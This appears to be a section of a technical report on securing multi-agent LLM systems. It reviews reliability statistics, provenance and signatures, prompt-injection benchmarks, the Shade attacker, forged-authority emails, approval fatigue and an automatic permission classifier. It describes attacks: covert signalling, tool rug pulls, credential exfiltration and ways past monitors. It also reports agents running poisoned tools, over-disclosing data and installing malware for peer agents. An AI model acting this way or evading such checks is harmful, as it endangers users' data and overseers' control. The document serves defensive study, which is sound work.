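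The main benefit of a deterministic worker is that an auditor can replay its runs. If the operator has logged the input, the seed and the exact installation, the auditor can run the worker again and check that the output matches the log. The auditor can also delete one suspicious sentence from a web page and see whether the harmful action disappears. If the worker's output varies, each comparison takes many runs. The Feynman experiment showed that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make replay reliable, but Xin and colleagues replayed runs exactly on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

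Determinism would not stop components from signalling to each other in secret, although the proposal also claims that it would. In the proposal's example, a summariser that has found a security hole passes the news on by alternating between two phrasings. A deterministic summariser could send the same message by using one phrasing whenever a document reveals a hole and the other whenever it does not. Determinism can even help an attacker, who can test attacks on a copy of the worker and know that any that succeed will succeed again under the same conditions.

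### What a thousand clean runs show

A record can't prove that a worker is safe, but it might show that failures are rare. How rare is a question for statistics. Assume that every run fails with the same unknown probability p and that runs do not influence one another. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

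By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on a worker's failure rate. A worker that fails about once in 333 runs would still have a 5% chance of producing that record.

A forecast of future failures also needs a prior, which is a statement of how likely each value of p seemed before the first run. The uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that the next m runs are clean as well is

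∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one failure is therefore m/(n + m + 1). When m and n are both 1,000, this is 1,000/2,001, or about one half.

| Clean runs so far | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the program has an even chance of failing within the next period of the same length.

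The uniform prior is pessimistic, since it starts with even odds that the worker fails more than half the time. Someone with good reason to expect a competent model would get a more favorable forecast. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but point out that the confidence then comes mainly from the prior belief. If the requirement is a median of a million hours before failure and the testers can run only a thousand hours, they essentially have to believe the system meets the requirement before they begin, and a clean test adds little to that belief.

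This kind of testing is too slow to measure very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. One test copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Developers of sub-agents have an easier task in some respects, because many jobs tolerate far more failures than flight control does and thousands of workers can run in parallel. Three million clean runs would lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a million, and that many runs may be affordable for a short task. But someone has to judge three million results, and a run counts as clean only because nobody noticed a failure. If the checks catch a fraction d of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(dn), so checks that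 miss half of them leave a bound of 0.6% after 1,000 apparently clean runs. Some failures are easy to miss, as when a model in the clinical experiment left out an order and nothing in the transcript indicated the omission.

A developer who finds a failure will usually change the worker's instructions, and the change may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long period without failures. Reliability also improves more slowly as testing continues, because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one military control system, testers at first needed about 22 hours of testing for each hour of average time between failures, but by the 130th failure they needed 70.

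### When the future differs from the past

All these calculations assume that future runs will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A worker's record of summarising 1,000 internal reports without trouble is little evidence of how it will handle customers' emails, which come from strangers.

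Some of those strangers may be attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose one ordinary input in ten million makes a worker leak data. The chance of meeting such an input in 1,000 ordinary runs is one in ten thousand, so the record will almost certainly be clean. An attacker who finds one of these inputs can send it every time. The record estimates the worker's average failure rate over ordinary inputs. However many runs it covers, it puts no limit on the failure rate for the worst input, which is the one an attacker looks for. An attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study, so a good score on their measures is not evidence that a worker can resist attacks.

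The worker may also change after someone has approved it. Its provider may update the model, or its tools may start to behave differently. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. *ETDI* (2025) describes an attack called a rug pull, in which a provider offers a harmless tool and changes what it does after the user approves it. The agent's software typically does not recheck the tool's full definition at each use, so if the name stays the same, the user may never see a new approval request.

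Most changes are probably ordinary maintenance, but they are frequent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the tools in its sample by the latest version. Version numbers are a poor guide to such changes. The MCP registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026). *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical test requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools drifted from their original behaviour, although no server's reported version changed. In a test with a rug pull, checking tools again before use reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

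A strict record-keeper would reset n to zero after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Similarly, Butler and Finelli point out that if a program's failure rate changes over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing than the million years above.

Unlike a worker, the bookkeeper remembers the past year and has a reputation to protect. A worker normally starts with a fresh context, so run 1,001 contains no trace of the thousand before it. Only the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, persist. Because every copy has the same weights, a thousand runs by a thousand copies provide as much evidence about them as a thousand runs by one. But a copy's behavior also depends on its context, and one hostile page there can change that behavior, however well earlier copies behaved. Records from testing may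 also be a poor guide to real use, because some models can tell the two apart and may behave differently in each.

### What a record supports

A record does support a statistical forecast for similar tasks, as long as the model, instructions and tools stay the same, nobody is choosing inputs to cause harm, and the checks catch most failures.

Suppose a worker has sorted 1,000 support tickets correctly. At the upper bound of a 0.3% error rate, it would send about 30 of the next 10,000 to the wrong queue. If each mistake takes ten minutes to correct, the company should plan for up to about five hours of extra work. It can reasonably accept that, or compare the figure with another worker's and choose the better worker.

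The worker's record on the same 1,000 tickets does not justify letting it delete the ticket database. One failure there could waste far more than five hours, and anyone who can submit a ticket can try to cause it.

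## Does it matter where a worker comes from?

An adequate boundary has to contain every possible worker, including a model from the best maker that has just read a hostile web page. A worker's origin, or provenance, is evidence only of how it will usually behave. This is true whether the worker runs a model from a respected maker, belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator, or is part of the company's own system.

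A worker's origin might still help an orchestrator choose among its workers, as long as the orchestrator doesn't give it too much weight. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models give it far too much.

### One risky worker among four

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, built a benchmark called TrustFork to test whether orchestrators judge workers by the evidence or by the label. In each task, an orchestrator has four workers for a job such as freeing disk space with an installed cleaning tool. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so every change goes through a worker it has authorised. Three of the workers serve the user, and the fourth has a private instruction to ignore risks, to carry out an attack hidden in the task, or to seek more control.

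The orchestrator may see a label giving each worker's model name, its tier (top or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could hide or swap these labels independently of the underlying models. The risk came from a worker's private instruction, whichever model the worker ran on, so even an accurate label would not have identified the risky worker.

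The 1,890 tasks cover 30 scenarios, with hazards such as poisoned add-ons, corrupted memory files and web pages containing injected commands. The researchers ran them on 16 agent systems, which paired eight orchestrator models from OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax with one or more of three harnesses. Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator consulted as many workers as the task required.

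When another worker contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in an average of 72.0% of cases across the 16 systems, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. When all four workers had answered and one of them recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

Family labels affected which workers' advice the orchestrator obtained. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and in 74.6% with swapped labels, which presented workers from other families as its own and workers from its own family as outsiders. Swapping the labels had a smaller effect on execution, which the risky response governed in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with swapped ones. In one disk-cleaning run with swapped labels, the orchestrator let an outsider labelled as its own family run the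 poisoned tool, which deleted every cache directory. The worker that was actually from its family only inspected the script, and a third worker checked the result after the deletion.

When all four workers had been consulted and contradicting evidence was available, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it came later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

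Warnings from another model family also seemed to work better, perhaps because copies of a model share errors. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a warning from a worker in its own family, compared with 3.3% after a warning from another family. But the two groups already differed before the warning, since the risky worker had been consulted first in 61.2% of the same-family cases and 23.6% of the others.

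### Which defences helped

Mao and colleagues tried three defences. One replaced all identities with neutral letters. Another, attestation, kept the labels but proved they were true. The last blocked each change until the worker had rechecked the evidence.

Hiding identities helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses. The orchestrator noticed risks more often and revised its decisions more readily, but the final state of the user's files improved much less. The table shows the terminal harm score, which ranges from 0 for a safe outcome to 100 for severe and lasting damage.

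| Defence | OpenCode harness | OpenClaw harness | Pi harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hidden identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attested identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

No defence lowered harm in every harness. Attestation raised it in all three, though by a negligible amount in OpenClaw. The researchers attribute this to the orchestrator trusting a label more when it comes with proof. Checking first improved six of eight scores in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, where a safer response reached the orchestrator in 20.0% of tasks. Checking first also more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode, from 153 to 341 seconds.

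These figures are a poor guide to how often multi-agent systems fail in ordinary use, because the researchers planted a risky worker in every task. The 72.0% measures how poorly orchestrators weigh evidence rather than how often users lose files, since acting on a risky worker's response does not always do damage. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 stuck with the contradicted response in every such case, yet it left less damage than all but one of the eight orchestrators in OpenCode.

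Another language model scored the runs. On 96 that human experts also scored, it agreed with them on 92.7% of judgements about whether the risky worker had kept control despite contradiction. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. That agreement is high enough to rely on large differences but not small ones, such as most of those in the table. The researchers also tested the defences with only one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3.

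Some of the difference in results between true and swapped labels may come from the models rather than the labels. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for each combination of seven labelling schemes, three risky goals and three rules about how many workers to consult. Each task also uses one of four mixes of models, and in the paired examples that the researchers print, the mix changes along with the label.

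Even with these reservations, the benchmark exposes a design flaw in such systems. Choosing a worker also determined what that worker could do, so trusting the wrong worker meant giving it access it should not have had. If the disk-cleaning job came with permission to delete only certain listed folders, the orchestrator's tendency to choose a related worker would matter much less.

### Requests from a fellow agent

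A worker may also trust whoever sends it work. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in July 2025 on whether they would install and run malicious software on a test machine. The request came directly from the user, from hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models (94.4%) complied at least once with the user, 15 (83.3%) with the document, and all 18 with the other agent, including three that had refused one or both of the other routes.

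The researchers tried six prompts on each model, up to three times each, and counted the model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. This standard favors the attacker, but it does not account for the result for fellow agents, because one of the six prompts worked on every model.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment does not quite separate that from two other explanations. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it may have complied because that was its role. It also did not see the suspicious text that had surrounded the command in the document, so it may have had less to be suspicious of. The consequence for a designer is much the same either way, since many real workers have exactly this role and see only what the orchestrator passes on.

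In a follow-up with three of the models, the researchers replaced general command-line access with a tool intended only for testing network connections. The second agent extracted the network address it needed and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. But the same tool did not stop the attack when it came from the user or a document, because the tool ran whatever text the model supplied. Its apparent protection in the multi-agent case depended on how the model happened to behave. With another tool, whose options could start other programs, the attack also succeeded through a fellow agent.

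An agent that trusts another agent may give away too much even when the request is reasonable. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between an agent holding sensitive information and another that needed some of it. For example, a project manager's agent might ask for staff costs. The total payroll would be enough, but the agent with the records might add names and individual salaries.

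The researchers created 19 scenes, set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony, and ran 1,488 conversations. They set the keeper's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured how often the keeper disclosed more than the task required. All results in this table come from the same agent software, AgentScope.

| Model | Low trust (0.1) | Default trust (0.5) | High trust (0.9) |
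|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Every model disclosed more at higher trust levels. The surrounding software also affected disclosure. With another framework, AutoGen, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 38% of conversations even at the lowest trust level. Unexpected or urgent requests led to excessive disclosure more often (41%) than open impersonation (20%), which was presumably easier for the models to recognise.

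Part of this rise was built into the experiment, because a higher trust setting also meant a looser disclosure check and more detailed answers. Xu and colleagues also report a trade-off in which trust makes agents better at their tasks but more likely to disclose information. But the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its disclosure rates, so they are not separate evidence of a benefit. The researchers also switched off tools, networking and memory, which makes the conversations simpler than those in real deployments.

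Two remedies reduced excessive disclosure at high trust in tests, but left a great deal of it. Splitting the sensitive information among several keepers cut Llama-3-8B's excessive disclosure at high trust from 71% to 38%, though it raised the figure at low trust from 5% to 15%. A guardian agent that reviewed answers before release cut the high-trust figure to 36%. If the keeper had access only to a tool that returns the total payroll, it could not reveal anyone's salary, however much it trusted the project manager's agent.

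### A summary that came from “us”

A system can also trust the text a worker produces. Anthropic warns against giving a sub-agent's output extra trust because it came from “us”, a danger it calls “multi-agent trust escalation”.

Suppose a worker reads a supplier's web page on which an attacker has changed the bank details, then reports to the orchestrator that the supplier has a new account number. If the orchestrator had read the page itself, the harness would have marked the text as a web tool result, and any scanner for outside content would have examined it. Instead, the false number arrives in the worker's own words, with nothing to show that it came from the web. Even if the worker is honest and its summary accurate, the claim is no more reliable than the page.

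The worker's message contains no instructions, so scanning it for them would not help. The orchestrator also cannot tell from the wording which statements came from the supplier's page and which came from the company's own records. A summary deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy source that influenced it, so the system needs to track those sources, for example with labels that travel with the data.

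Sub-agents can also make outside content safer. A worker can read a hostile page in isolation and return a few structured facts, so the orchestrator never sees the raw text. Anthropic presents this as a trade-off. It leaves an attacker less room to write instructions, but the benefit depends on whether the orchestrator keeps treating the returned facts as outside information.

Local files can gain unearned trust in the same way. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project, whose settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the settings as it started and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The fix was to wait for the developer's answer before reading such files. Anthropic advises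 treating local configuration like a request from the internet, since it may well have come from there.

### What signatures and identity prove

Provenance does have important uses, and there are good ways to establish it. A software maker signs a file by using a secret key to compute a short code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since the holder of the secret key signed it. In attestation, a trusted component examines what a machine is running and signs a statement about it. With authenticated identity, an agent presents a credential that ties its requests to an account, and through that account to a person or company.

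These methods stop impostors. A supplier can't quietly substitute another version of a tool if the company pins the signed one, and an attacker can't pass off one model as another if the harness checks which model is answering. When something goes wrong, investigators can find out which agent acted and who is responsible for it, and the operator can cancel its access without locking out everyone else. In Cowork, each session has its own limited token, which can be revoked independently of the user's credentials. Anthropic regards it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and the answer may be a blend of the two.

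None of this shows that an agent will keep to its task, since a hijacked worker still passes an identity check. A signature covers a file's contents but not what the model reads later. In TrustFork, attestation correctly identified the model each worker ran on, but the danger was in the worker's private instruction. Anthropic writes, “An audited connector isn't the same as audited data.” A company can audit the connector that links an agent to the code-sharing site GitHub and find no malware, yet the connector can still load a poisoned document into the agent's context.

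The problem is especially clear on supercomputers, where many research groups share storage and an agent usually has all the access of the scientist who started it. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call the main danger a "hijacked authorized agent". Such an agent has a valid login and permission to read the files, and it sends data out over the encrypted connection to its language model, a connection the site has to allow. They conclude that "agent identity is not a sufficient security primitive".

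The paper's system, AEGIS, attests to what an agent does. It does not offer better proof of identity, despite the paper's title. Before a job starts, AEGIS compiles a list of the folders, network addresses, tools and data volumes the task may use, and ties the list to that job's number. A monitor in each machine's operating system then records file accesses, network connections and program launches. Once a second it sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the report with the list. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job, withdraw its access to shared files, suspend it or terminate it. The verifier also compares agents with one another, so it can detect when one agent leaves data in a shared folder for another to pick up.

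AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers staged, in three trials of each, with a median delay of about half a second. In a separate controlled comparison, none of the simpler methods caught more than two of the four, and AEGIS caught only three without its optional list of known injection patterns. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions in six workflows. The tests were small, and the designers chose the attacks themselves.

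AEGIS also detects an attack only after it has begun. In the staged attacks, between 50 and 519 bytes typically left the machine before detection, and even 50 bytes can hold a password. A worker could therefore send out a secret in its first half-second, so AEGIS cannot guarantee that no secret ever leaves. It can still stop a larger theft partway through. Li and colleagues acknowledge the delay and add that the protection is only as good as the list of permitted actions. The design still relies on identity, because the verifier must identify the job it is monitoring to apply the right list.

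### The limits of inspecting origins

Signatures prove only where software came from. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed why inspecting how it was made may not be enough either, even for ordinary programs whose source code anyone can read.

The lecture describes a compiler altered to add a secret password, valid for every account, whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change. The compiler was written in the language it translated, so each new version had to be compiled by the old one. Thompson made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the result. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Each compiler would still insert them into the next, and a reviewer could read the complete source of the compiler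 and the login program without finding anything wrong.

Thompson concluded in his lecture that “You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself.” But the lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. This is the best argument for relying on provenance, because if inspection cannot show whether code is safe, the best remaining evidence is its maker's honesty and competence.

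That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an honest programmer who used Thompson's compiler would have unknowingly passed on the flaw under a valid signature. The makers of language models are in a worse position because they can't read a model's behaviour from its weights as a programmer reads source code, and the training data come from many people they have never met.

Some coding agents write new versions of themselves. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines three such agents to see whether an attacker could corrupt them by poisoning the benchmarks they work with. Not every combination of vulnerability, benchmark and model produced a workable attack. But when an agent descends from earlier agents, it is no longer enough to trust the people who wrote the software.

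Thompson's argument also applies to boundaries, because isolation software and proxies are compiled too. Thompson notes that a flaw in the hardware's low-level code would be almost impossible to detect. Origin does matter for the parts in the trusted computing base, so an operator has good reason to insist on a known maker and a valid signature for the proxy.

An operator can reasonably use the maker's reputation to choose a model for the worker behind the proxy, since a better model will do better work and cause fewer problems where the boundary has a gap. The worker's access should be the same whichever model the operator chooses.

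## Why not rely on training or human approval?

A boundary takes work to build and keeps workers from doing some useful things. Two other safeguards are easier to add. Developers can train the model to resist bad instructions and add classifiers, which are programs (often smaller language models) that flag attacks or dangerous actions. They can also have a person approve each risky step. Both safeguards make harm less common, sometimes much less. Neither is adequate in the sense defined earlier, because some possible worker will get past it. The case for relying on them therefore depends on how often that happens.

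### How far training has come

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that prompt injections against its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could learn from each failure. The figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

If each of the 100 attempts had the same independent 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

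1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The measured rate is lower, and rounding alone could explain that, since a true rate of 0.05% rounds to 0.1% and gives 4.9% after 100 attempts. The 0.1% is also an average over many scenarios, which probably vary in difficulty. Suppose the model never fails in 19 out of 20 scenarios and fails 2% of the time in the other one. The average for one attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 4.3% of scenarios, because extra attempts don't help in the other 19. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would succeed more often. Testers can't work out a persistent attacker's success rate from the rate for one attempt, so they have to measure it.

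Rates have fallen quickly from one model to the next. The table's Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the July 2026 figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's most capable public model at the time.

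| Model | Gray Swan test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming, May 2026 | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | Indirect Prompt Injection, July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
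| Fable 5.1 | Indirect Prompt Injection, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |

The tests differ, so the table shows the direction of progress but not its precise rate. Opus 5 did worse in September than in July, probably because the later results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Other companies' models did much worse. Attacks on the best of them in September, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases, and attacks on most of the others succeeded in 24% to 53%.

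The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed in tests from February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attempt in 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. By September, Anthropic reported only two successes in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 on screen-based tasks.

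### The same model, a better attacker

The September system card also contains the best evidence against relying on such figures. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks by trial and error. In 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version, using longer training and more varied attacks. The new version succeeded against the same model in 90.93% of attempts in the same scenarios, and at least once in every scenario. Adding probes, which are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the success rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

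Fable 5.1 did better, with attacks succeeding on 56.87% of attempts without probes and 12.80% with them. Anthropic uses another classifier to catch requests that might help with hacking, and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in this test went there. Without probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against hacking had therefore weakened the defence against these attacks, a problem testers can easily miss when they examine each safeguard separately.

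Anthropic regards the new Shade as a stress test, not a realistic opponent. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios used to score it, whereas a real attacker usually can't study the target and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair reason not to expect a 90% failure rate in practice. But a designer could not have predicted the 90.93% from the 2.68%, and can't know how good the next attacker will be.

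### Can a model always tell?

Optimists expect training to eventually solve prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software, but it also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. According to Schneier on Security, prevention is impossible in general, though it is improving in specific cases. A reader there objected that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart, as Zverev and colleagues have begun to do.

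*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that agents may remain vulnerable even if they can perfectly separate instructions from data. Suppose someone emails an agent that handles travel refunds, asking for a refund and saying that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent should pay only if the department head did approve the refund, but if it ignores every such statement, it will also refuse people who are entitled to refunds.

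The argument runs as follows. An action is appropriate or not because of facts about its context, such as who is asking and on whose authority. An attacker can state a false version of those facts under which the action would be appropriate. If the agent can't check the statement before it has to decide, it has the same information in the honest case and the forged one. It must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both. The chance of carrying out the attack is p, the chance of refusing the honest request is 1 − p, and

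p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these two error rates is 50% or more. Better training can change p, but it can't lower both rates at once.

This part of the argument is a proof, but it assumes that two indistinguishable cases exist, that the attacker can produce the forged one, and that there is a settled answer about which action is appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. They also argue, informally, that these cases will become common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each method of verification covers only some of them. A signed approval or a call to the department head would remove the problem in the refund example.

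The proof also applies to any decision-maker, so a human clerk who had only the email would do no better. It applies to boundaries too. Taking away the agent's payment tool sets p to zero, so someone else must handle every honest refund. The proof does not account for how often forgeries occur. If they are very rare and the sums are small, paying every time may be the sensible policy.

The paper's experiments show that current models fall far short of even this limit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks such as summarising messages, with no permission to send any. When ordinary emails claimed that the user had authorised a reply, the assistant sent one in 0.67% of cases. A second copy of Sonnet 4.6, acting as the attacker, then revised the emails over as many as 15 rounds, in three separate series. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios,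 most often by forging words from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The setup favoured the attacker, which had the assistant's instructions. Those instructions also told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, although asking would have been the simplest way to get the missing evidence.

Defences aimed at hidden commands did little here. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier scored 0.43 and 0.59 at detecting the emails with false claims of authority, where guessing scores 0.5. A version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of these emails, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that the training taught the model to resist one particular style of attack, or assumed a simpler situation.

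### Why people approve almost everything

A person can sometimes get evidence that a model lacks, but may pay less attention to each approval request as the number of requests grows. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the program asked for permission before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests, which Anthropic attributes to approval fatigue.

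Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than an ordinary developer because they weren't working on their own projects, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them.

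By August 2026 the approval rate for permission prompts had reached 97%, yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People seem to take more care over questions about what they want than over repeated requests to run commands, which suggests asking them about a few large decisions. Many users have taken the less careful option of switching off permission checks to avoid the interruptions, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start that way.

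Sub-agents add to the work of approving actions. If 20 workers each take 50 steps that need approval, a person who spends ten seconds on each step will need almost three hours. The person may also not know why a worker three levels down the tree is trying to delete a file. Anthropic used a sandbox to cut the number of approval prompts by 84%, then gave many of the remaining decisions to a model.

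### An automatic approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this replacement. Safe actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. For everything else, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps most injected text away from it.

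In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions, meaning those that go further than the user would have wanted, and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. The 0.4% figure comes from 10,000 real tool calls, but the 83% figure comes from only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted some of these misses to reduce false alarms. A fast first check missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless commands, so Anthropic added a second check that clears most of the false alarms but also lets through some overeager actions that the first check caught.

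In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This resembles the problem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, although here the user is honest and only vague.

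Delegation makes consent even harder to judge. Inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's assignment replaces the user's message, so any task the orchestrator assigns looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator assigns a task, while the user's words are still available for comparison. The classifier runs again on the sub-agent's full history of actions when the sub-agent returns, in case something it read has redirected it. This second check only attaches a warning to the result.

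An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old branches of a project. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because the classifier never reviewed file edits. These tasks were much harder than typical use, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, but it shows how much the miss rate depends on how clear the request is.

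The approver has improved since. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the approver, and its miss rate across those attacks and a set Anthropic had never seen fell from 12% to 7%. There is good evidence that the approver does better than a typical user clicking through prompts, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

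### When the user is the way in

Training and human approval both treat the user as the source of legitimate instructions, but an attacker can deceive the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among its routine steps, the prompt told the agent to send login credentials to an outside address. The request deceived the colleague, who ran the prompt. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

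A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to flag, since the user had supplied the instructions. Asking the employee to approve each step might have helped, but they already believed the task was genuine. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by blocking the connection.

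Auto mode now includes rules against sending secrets outside, which the classifier should apply even when the user asks it to send them. The classifier therefore doesn't have to rely on the user's intent, but it still has to recognise that an action would send a secret. Blocking the connection stops the transfer even if the classifier misses it.

### Where no boundary can be drawn

The best argument for these defences is that much useful work can't be done within a hard boundary. A worker that answers customers' emails must know something about the customers and write to strangers. A list of permitted destinations can't separate a helpful answer from one that reveals too much, so the model has to judge the difference. Anthropic accepts this and writes that the model layer "has to pick up the slack" where controls on the environment are unavailable.

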